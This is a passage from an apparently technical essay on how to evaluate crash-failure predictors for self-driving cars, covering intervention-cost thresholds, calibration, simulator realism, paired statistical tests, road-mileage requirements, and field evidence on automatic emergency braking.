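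Other evidence suggests that missed failures damage trust more than false alarms do. Chen and Liu (2025), in *Impact of Road Event Recognition Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles on Driver Trust*, had 60 people supervise a simulated automated car that sometimes asked them to take over. After the car failed to warn them of an obstacle, participants reacted 0.41 seconds more slowly at the next takeover. After a false request, they reacted 0.14 seconds faster, a difference that could be due to chance. They also trusted the car more when its errors were false alarms than when they were misses. Raising the threshold to protect drivers' trust could therefore reduce it overall by causing more misses.

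These experiments had far fewer false alarms per real event than the example at the start of this section. In the least reliable condition of Chen and Liu's study, participants received six false requests in 18 minutes, but the drives also included real obstacles. Nobody has tested how drivers respond after 1,440 false alarms and no failure, which would take 100 hours of driving per participant. Drivers would probably lose much more trust than they did in these experiments.

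When drivers respond less reliably, the rescue rate falls for all alarms, including correct ones. A developer who lowers the threshold to raise recall could therefore prevent fewer failures.

### How likely a crash must be to justify intervening

With estimates of the costs, a developer can calculate when an intervention is worthwhile. Let *p* be the probability that the car will crash if nothing intervenes, *C* the cost of a crash, *r* the rescue rate and *c* the cost of a needless intervention. If the car was going to crash, intervening saves *rC* on average. If it was going to be safe, intervening costs *c*. The car should therefore intervene when

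*p* × *r* × *C* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *rC*)

If a crash is as bad as 10,000 needless interventions (*c* = 1 and *C* = 10,000) and the rescue rate is 50%, the threshold is 1/5,001, or about 0.0002. The car should therefore intervene even if it has a 99.98% chance of being safe.

By this standard, the predictor from the start of the section may be worth having. In 100 hours, its 1,440 false alarms cost 1,440 units, and if it catches the one failure, it saves 5,000 units on average. It would not be worthwhile if each false alarm cost more than about 3.5 units.

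A false alarm can easily cost more than that, because *c* has to include the risk that the intervention itself causes a crash. If *d* is the cost of the delay and discomfort and *h* is the harm rate, then

*c* = *d* + *hC*

If one in 1,000 needless hard brakings causes a crash, *c* rises from 1 to 11. The false alarms then cost 15,840 units, three times what the predictor saves, and the threshold rises to about 0.2%. With a harm rate of 15%, which Guan and Li's corrections had in difficult scenarios, the threshold would be about 23%. If crashes are the only cost, *d* is zero and the formula reduces to *h*/(*h* + *r*), the break-even point given earlier for AI agents.

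The threshold also depends on the response, so a car could respond in stages. Suppose easing off the accelerator costs 0.1 and prevents 10% of crashes, while hard braking costs 11 and prevents 50%. Easing off is worthwhile above a crash probability of about 0.01%. Hard braking becomes the better choice above about 0.27%, where its additional benefit exceeds its additional cost.

The formula treats every decision as the last chance to act. In practice, the car can often wait a quarter of a second for a clearer view, and waiting is sensible if the rescue rate will hardly fall in that time.

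### Why small probabilities have to be accurate

To use such a threshold, the developer needs a calibrated predictor, meaning that out of 10,000 moments with an output of 0.0002, two should lead to a crash. Calibration made little difference to the budget curve, but it matters here because the output's value determines whether the car brakes.

Suppose the predictor's outputs are ten times too high. The car starts to intervene when the true probability of failure is 0.00002. At that probability, an intervention saves 0.1 units on average and costs 1. If the outputs are ten times too low, the car doesn't intervene until the true probability reaches 0.002, although an intervention just below that level would save about 10 units on average and cost 1. The area under the ROC curve is the same in both cases.

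The way developers train predictors makes such errors likely. Because failures are rare, a developer might train on equal numbers of failures and safe moments. Suppose the eight decisions before each failure in the opening example count as failures. In real driving, only one decision in 180,000 would then count as a failure, so an output of 0.5 from this predictor would mean a probability of about 1 in 180,000. The threshold of 0.0002 would correspond to an output of about 0.97.

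This correction works only if the training examples otherwise resemble real driving, and checking it requires a lot of data. To confirm a predicted crash probability of 0.0002 to within about half its value, an evaluator needs to observe about 16 crashes, which requires roughly 80,000 independent moments when the predictor gives that output.

Many predictors don't output probabilities. *AutoAgent0* set its uncertainty monitor to trigger at a score of about 0.923, chosen using 40 separate routes, and states that the score is not a calibrated probability of failure. A developer can still apply the cost rule to such a predictor by lowering its threshold step by step. Each step catches some additional failures but adds some false alarms, and is worthwhile if it adds fewer than *rC*/*c* false alarms per additional failure caught, or 5,000 with the original costs.

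### Whose costs count

The calculation needs values for *c* and *C*, and the people who choose these values often don't bear the consequences. Passengers lose time when a robotaxi stops for no reason, and the driver behind may run into it. Pedestrians gain most from a cautious car and lose little when it stalls. The operator pays to recover stalled cars.

When researchers choose a score, they also decide how much weight to give unnecessary interventions and missed failures, often without saying so. Grewal and colleagues did this by weighting recall more than precision. The success rate in *AutoAgent0* treats hitting a pedestrian and standing still equally, as one failed route each.

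The effect is visible in a test in which the researchers varied how strict the rule-based checks were. They ran the full system on 34 routes at six settings:

| Minimum score for a path | Successful routes | Collisions | Routes that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 24 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.40 | 29 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.43 | 30 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.45 | 28 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.60 | 26 | 1 | 8 |
| 0.84 | 22 | 0 | 12 |

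The researchers use a setting of 0.43, which had the highest success rate. If a collision is as bad as *K* stalled cars, the total harm, measured in stalled cars, is 2*K* + 2 at 0.43 and 12 at 0.84, the strictest setting. That setting is therefore better whenever *K* is more than five, although it has the lowest success rate in the table. Few road authorities would set *K* at five or lower for hitting a pedestrian.

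With so few routes, the exact break-even value means little. The settings 0.43 and 0.45 accept nearly the same paths, so the difference between two and five collisions is probably mostly chance. A stalled car can also be dangerous, for example on a motorway. In that case, the penalty for a stall would have to include that risk.

A developer can publish the whole trade-off curve and let others choose their own threshold. For each threshold, the curve would show the crashes prevented per 1,000 hours and the lost availability, measured for instance as needless interventions per hour or minutes of delay. A road authority and a taxi operator could then weigh safety against delay differently using the same results. The curve should come from closed-loop runs, since a recording doesn't show how long a car remains stopped after a false alarm. It also needs error bars, or readers may choose a threshold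 that looks best only by chance.

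## How far a measured safety gain can be trusted

A safety gain measured in closed loop applies to one combination of driving model, failure predictor, fallback controller, scenarios and simulator. Defenders of offline evaluation can argue that this makes it less trustworthy than recall on real recordings, which at least contain real roads, camera images and traffic. Guan and colleagues partly agree, writing in their survey that closed-loop simulation cannot by itself establish that its results hold on real roads.

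*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a measured safety gain can depend on the driving model. The paper tests the same safety add-on, with the same settings, on three driving models in the CARLA simulator. The add-on adjusts the planned path, rejects paths that come too close to the predicted positions of other road users, and brakes if a radar detects an obstacle too near the car.

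| Driving model | Routes | Collisions, without and with the add-on | Change | Average share of route completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 220 | 117 → 97 | −17% | 56% → 72% |
| UniAD | 11 | 17 → 9 | −47% | 59% → 61% |
| DriveTransformer | 11 | 20 → 5 | −75% | 85% → 71% |

The add-on reduced collisions by 75% with DriveTransformer but by only 17% with VAD, so a supplier who had tested only DriveTransformer might promise too much to a customer who uses VAD. VAD also drove further with the add-on, so its collisions per kilometre fell by 31%. DriveTransformer completed less of its routes with the add-on, which could explain part of its 75% reduction. In a separate test on 36 routes, Hu and colleagues removed the part of the add-on that rewards progress. Collisions fell from 10 to 2, but the number of completed routes also fell, from 22 to 15. They warn that a stalled car may never reach the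 dangerous part of a scenario.

As in the *AutoAgent0* tests, the simulator paused while the software computed. VAD and the add-on together took about 230 milliseconds per control step, although the car needed a new command every 50 milliseconds. At 20 metres per second, a real car would travel more than four metres in 230 milliseconds.

A safety gain measured on one set of scenarios can become a loss on another. Guan and Li's corrections, for example, would do net harm in traffic where only 1% of scenarios are unsafe.

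### Replayed and reactive traffic

Simulators based on recorded drives handle other road users in two ways, which *MISTY* (2026) describes for nuPlan. In the non-reactive setting, every other road user repeats its recorded movements, whatever the self-driving car does. In the reactive setting, a car-following formula adjusts the speed of other vehicles to keep them at a distance from the vehicle ahead. Replayed traffic is realistic only while the simulated car stays close to where the recorded car was, though *CarPLAN* (2026) describes it as reflecting real-world driving conditions.

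The way a test simulates other traffic can change which driving system looks better. In one set of results in *MISTY*, a learned planner called Diffusion Planner beat the rule-based PDM-Closed by 75.7 points to 65.1 in replayed traffic, but lost by 68.6 to 75.2 in reactive traffic. PDM-Closed may have an advantage in reactive traffic because it plans with the same car-following formula that controls the simulated vehicles.

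In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran four driving models through 656 pairs of episodes on real streets reconstructed in a simulator, with replayed traffic in one run and reactive traffic in the other. Collisions that were not the self-driving car's fault occurred in 195 episodes with replayed traffic and in 9 with reactive traffic. In nearly all of the 195, a replayed vehicle rear-ended the self-driving car after it had fallen behind its recorded position. Only 6% followed hard braking. Collisions that were the car's fault occurred in 113 episodes with replayed traffic and 139 with reactive traffic, a difference that could be due to chance.

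The choice between replayed and reactive traffic matters a great deal for failure predictors, because they usually intervene by slowing the car. Replayed traffic doesn't respond to the car, so almost any slowing counts as harmful and the harm rate looks too high. Reactive traffic could make the rate look too low, because the simulated drivers are always paying attention.

Suppose two cars travel at 20 metres per second, 30 metres apart, and the front car brakes needlessly at 6 metres per second squared. If the driver behind can brake equally hard, they avoid a collision by reacting within 1.5 seconds. A driver who takes two seconds hits the stopped car at about 39 km/h. In simulation, a replayed vehicle that did not brake in the recording always hits the front car, while a simulated driver who reacts instantly never does. The true harm rate depends on how many real drivers take longer than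 1.5 seconds, so an evaluator should simulate a realistic range of reaction times. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether their reactive traffic matches real driving.

### Rendered and reconstructed camera images

Simulators such as CARLA render camera images from hand-built 3D models, which look noticeably different from real streets. Simulators such as AlpaSim, which reconstruct real streets from recorded drives, produce more realistic images, but only near the path of the recording car. According to *Argus* (2026), this is why AlpaSim keeps the simulated car within four metres of that path.

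Traffic in AlpaSim repeats the recording, so if the car brakes in its lane, the vehicle behind does not react, although the camera images remain fairly reliable. If the car swerves around an obstacle, the images become less reliable and the car may leave the corridor.

Li and colleagues measured the loss of image quality by how well a driving model, UniAD, could detect objects. Its detection score was 0.380 on real images, 0.265 on images reconstructed from the recorded path and 0.242 on images from three metres to the side. Reconstruction alone therefore caused most of the loss. Their simulator also marks the moments when the car is close enough to the recorded path, in position and direction, for its images to be trusted. In reactive traffic, only 64% of the collisions that were the car's fault happened at such moments. Bad images could have contributed to the rest.

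Bad images could make a failure predictor look better than it is. SelfOracle, for example, raises an alarm when a camera image looks unfamiliar. In a reconstructed scene, the images get worse as the car drifts away from the recorded path, which is also when it is likely to leave the road. The predictor could then appear to foresee road departures when it was only detecting blur. An evaluator can check for this by moving the camera sideways in safe scenes and counting the alarms.

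*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) tests whether the way the images are produced affects the results. It ran four kinds of driving model through 501 scenes, first with reconstructed images and then with images from a generative model. The ranking by total incidents stayed the same, which is reassuring for someone choosing between driving models. But both sets of results came from a simulator and included only incidents within four metres of the recorded path. An unchanged ranking also doesn't show that the number of crashes is right.

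### Comparisons with real vehicles

A simulator can give false confidence by missing failures that happen in reality, or raise false alarms about failures that happen only in simulation. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction and reviews 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving. Of these, 132 compared simulation directly with reality, but they often compared camera images or vehicle movements rather than crashes. Only 61 reported more than one kind of measurement, such as image quality together with safety outcomes. There is therefore little evidence on which differences between simulation and reality change the result of a safety test.

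Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated matching tests in four ways with a small car on indoor tracks:

- in a simulator
- with the real car moving but receiving simulated sensor data
- with the real car receiving real sensor data into which software had inserted virtual objects
- with the real car and real obstacles.

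Some failures occurred in one kind of test but not in another. Differences in what the sensors detected affected the driving more than differences in how the car moved. The kind of test that added virtual objects to real images came closest to reality.

That version looks well suited to testing failure predictors. A developer could put a virtual pedestrian in front of a real car on a closed track and see whether the alarm sounds and the brakes work in time, without endangering anyone. But the evidence comes from a toy-sized car in two rooms, which is very different from stopping a full-size car at 100 km/h.

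In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) took 138 real drives by full-size cars through intersections and reconstructed each one in a simulator, using the same driving software. The correlation between real and simulated values was above 0.9 for two measurements, the closest distance to another vehicle and the distance from the centre of the lane.

They used this correlation to get more information from a limited number of real drives. For each real drive, *F* is the real measurement and *G* the simulated one. The simulator also supplies *G* for many further drives. The estimate of the real average is

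average of (*F* − *βG*) over the paired drives + average of *βG* over the further simulated drives

The factor *β* sets how much weight the simulator gets. If the simulator always makes the distance one metre too short, the error cancels out, because it appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign. With *n* paired drives, *k* further simulated drives, a correlation of *ρ* and the best choice of *β*, the variance of the estimate falls to this share of what the real drives alone would give:

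1 − *ρ*² × *k* / (*k* + *n*)

Using the simulator reduced the variance of the estimated closest distance at intersections by 83%. Without it, the same precision would have required 807 real drives instead of 138. A different measurement in nuPlan had a correlation of 0.43, and at that level even unlimited simulation could reduce the variance by only 18%.

The method could in principle apply to a failure predictor, but the high correlations don't establish that a simulated safety gain is accurate. Luo and colleagues measured average distances, not crashes, and they note that averages may not capture safety-critical behaviour. A simulator might reproduce ordinary driving well but misrepresent what happens after emergency braking. To use the method for a safety gain, a developer would need matching real and simulated measurements of the predictor's effect.

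### Counting only the outcomes that changed

Even a perfectly realistic simulator can give a misleading result by chance. When each scenario is run both with and without the predictor, the scenarios that end the same way do not show whether the predictor prevents more crashes than it causes. The standard test, McNemar's test or a sign test, therefore uses only the scenarios whose outcome changed. If the predictor had no net effect, each of these would be equally likely to be a prevented crash or a new one.

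If the predictor prevents eight crashes and causes two, the result is not significant at the usual 5% level, because ten coin tosses give a split at least this uneven about 11% of the time. This holds whether the test had 100 scenarios or 10,000. The smallest change that can be significant is six outcomes, all in the same direction.

The test assumes that the scenarios are independent. Ten scenarios cut from the same drive may all contain the same slow lorry, so an evaluator should count them as a group. It also matters which measurement a paper tested. Hu and colleagues report strong statistical evidence that their add-on improved VAD's driving score and route completion, but they give no test for the fall in collisions from 117 to 97. If the two counts were independent, the difference of 20 would have a standard error of about 15. A paired test might be more precise, but it would require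 knowing which routes changed.

Simulators also add noise. When Li and colleagues repeated episodes without changing anything, roughly 5 to 10% of them switched between collision and no collision. In 1,000 paired runs, 5% noise would produce about 25 apparent rescues and 25 apparent harms even with no predictor. If the predictor prevented 50 crashes and caused 5, the evaluator would count about 75 prevented and 30 caused. The net gain would still be about right, but the harm would appear to be six times its true size. The evaluator can measure this noise by running the baseline twice.

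### A guarantee that does not cover closed-loop use

Some developers try to avoid this uncertainty with a mathematical guarantee. Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, provide one for clearance, the smallest distance between the car and any other road user over the next four seconds. They use a method called conformal calibration, which corrects a prediction according to how wrong similar predictions have been:

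1. For each of 150 recorded drives, a planner selects a path, and the system predicts its clearance.
2. The recording shows where the other road users actually went. The system subtracts the actual clearance from the predicted one to find how much too optimistic it was.
3. The system sorts the 150 errors from smallest to largest and takes the 136th as its correction.
4. For a new drive, it subtracts the correction from the predicted clearance. If the result is zero or more, the path receives a certificate.

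If the new drive comes from the same population as the other 150, its error is equally likely to take any rank among the 151, so it has at most a 15/151 chance, just under 10%, of exceeding the 136th error. The actual clearance is therefore no smaller than the corrected one in at least 90% of drives. This holds even when the predictions are poor, although poor predictions make the correction larger and certificates rarer.

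On 150 further drives, the corrected clearance held in 93 to 97% of cases. With a single forecast for the other road users, the correction was 1.43 metres and 69% of paths received a certificate. When the system averaged the worst of many possible futures, the correction fell to 0.03 metres and 87% of paths received a certificate.

The guarantee limits the share of all drives that are both certified and unsafe, so the share of certified drives that are unsafe can be higher. It also covers only recordings, in which other road users don't react to the selected path. If the check makes the car change its path, the next prediction starts from a situation that the planner alone might never have reached.

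Chang and Ahmed also tested a version of the check in closed loop, in 50 paired nuPlan scenarios with replayed traffic. This version replaced the planner's path when the predicted clearance was negative. It didn't use the correction, and they state that the guarantee doesn't cover it.

The check intervened in 23 of the 50 scenarios. The overall collision result stayed the same. The average minimum clearance rose from 1.223 to 1.238 metres, and the share of time spent within a metre of another road user fell from 25.0% to 23.8%. Chang and Ahmed took into account that the scenarios came from only 30 drives. They don't claim that the check made the driving safer, because the intervals for the differences in clearance generally include zero.

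Fifty scenarios were too few to show whether the check reduces crashes. If it prevented a crash in 5% of scenarios and caused none, it would change two or three outcomes on average, and the sign test requires at least six changed outcomes for a significant result.

### How many miles a road test needs

A road test would avoid the problems of simulation, but crashes on the road are rare. Suppose a company drives half of its fleet with the predictor and half without it. Let *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ be the crash rates per million miles in the two halves. If crashes are independent, the number of miles that each half has to drive, in millions, is

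miles = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*λ*₁ + *λ*₂) / (*λ*₁ − *λ*₂)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

| Crashes per million miles without the predictor | With the predictor | Miles for each half of the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 47 million |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | about 350 million |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.5 billion |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 3.5 billion |

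The fleet needs about 700 million miles in total to detect a fall from 1.0 to 0.8. That is more than three times the 200 million fully autonomous miles cited in the title of Waymo's 2026 article, and the company would have replaced the driving model several times before the fleet had driven that far. The last row could represent serious crashes, which are rarer and matter more.

Simulation needs far less driving because an evaluator can choose dangerous scenarios and run each one with and without the predictor. Suppose a car crashes in 10% of scenarios without the predictor, and the predictor prevents a crash in 3% of scenarios and causes one in 1%. This is also a 20% reduction, and about 780 paired scenarios would be enough to detect it with the same probability. But the estimate would be precise only for the simulator, because its error bars would not include the difference between the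 simulator and the road.

### What would have happened without a takeover

Waymo has published a method that combines real driving with a few seconds of simulation. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, analysed 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix in 2019, during which a trained operator could take over. They also included 65,000 miles without an operator. For each takeover, they estimated whether the car would otherwise have touched another road user:

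1. The simulation starts with the car's actual position and speed at the takeover. It runs the software version that the car was using at the time and calculates where the car would have gone.
2. The researchers check whether this path overlaps with the recorded paths of other road users.
3. If it does, a model of human behaviour replaces the other road user's recorded path. The model includes a reaction time and limits on braking and steering, and Waymo calibrated it on real collisions and near-collisions.
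4. If the two still touch, the researchers estimate how severe the impact would have been.

The third step avoids the main fault of replayed traffic, which is that other drivers don't react to the software's actions. If the software had slowed down where the operator accelerated, the driver behind would probably have slowed down too.

The result was 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones. Eight of the 47 involved an actual or expected airbag deployment, and Waymo expected none to cause severe or life-threatening injuries. In 14 of the 18 actual contacts, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. Only two of the 29 simulated contacts were rear-end collisions, so the operators' takeovers mostly prevented other kinds of collision.

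The simulation produced 29 contacts, and more than 99.9% of takeovers would not have led to one, so there were at least 29,000 takeovers. These include every time the automated mode ended, and only a tiny fraction were for safety reasons, so it isn't useful to call most of them false alarms.

Schwall and colleagues call such simulations "informative, but not definitive". Their model gives one response to each situation, although real drivers vary, and a different model could change the count. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) also names human reactions as a main difficulty and concludes that neither simulation nor real driving is enough on its own.

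A developer could use the same method for a failure predictor by treating each of its interventions on the road as a takeover. The alarm, the braking and the reactions of other drivers would all be real, and the developer would simulate only what would have happened in the next few seconds without the intervention. Crashes that the predictor failed to prevent would appear in the record as actual crashes. The simulations would also provide the labels missing from Salako and Muhammad's log of interventions, though each label would still depend on the model of human behaviour. The 2020 results measure only human operators, not how well a program would choose when to intervene.

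### Evidence from automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking, which millions of cars already have, uses radar or cameras to predict a collision and brakes if the driver does not. Researchers can judge it by crash records because so many cars have it that even rare events happen often enough to measure.

The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers share data with the US road safety agency, reported in 2025 that automatic emergency braking roughly halved crashes in which a car hits the vehicle ahead. It reduced crashes with pedestrians and cyclists by only about 9%. A safety gain measured in one type of scenario may therefore be a poor guide to the gain in another, even with the same car.

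Field data can also reveal harm. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found in 2017 that cars with both a collision warning and automatic braking hit the vehicle ahead half as often as cars without them. But other vehicles hit the equipped cars from behind 20% more often, plausibly because of sudden braking.

These studies show that a system that predicts crashes and brakes can prevent many crashes in real traffic. They don't show how many of the system's alarms were correct, because crash records rarely include avoided crashes. Comparing cars with and without the system also requires adjusting for differences between their drivers.

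Emergency braking backs up a human driver. A driver looking at a phone and a radar that misses a stopped car fail for unrelated reasons, but a driving model and its failure predictor may use the same camera and so fail together. Suppose the driving model misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the predictor misses one in ten. If their errors are unrelated, both miss one pedestrian in 10,000. If low sun blinds them both, that rate could be close to one in 1,000, and the predictor would add almost nothing.

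The US rule on automatic emergency braking, issued in 2024, also requires two tests for false activations. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. At 80 km/h, the system must add less than 0.25 *g* of braking, or about 2.5 metres per second squared. These tests can catch two known causes of needless braking, but they can't measure how often it happens, so a system that brakes needlessly once in 10,000 miles would probably pass both.

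A developer can measure the rate of needless interventions on the road much sooner than the safety gain. If a car drives 30,000 miles without a needless intervention, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000 miles. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the distance needed to show that the same predictor reduces crashes by a fifth.
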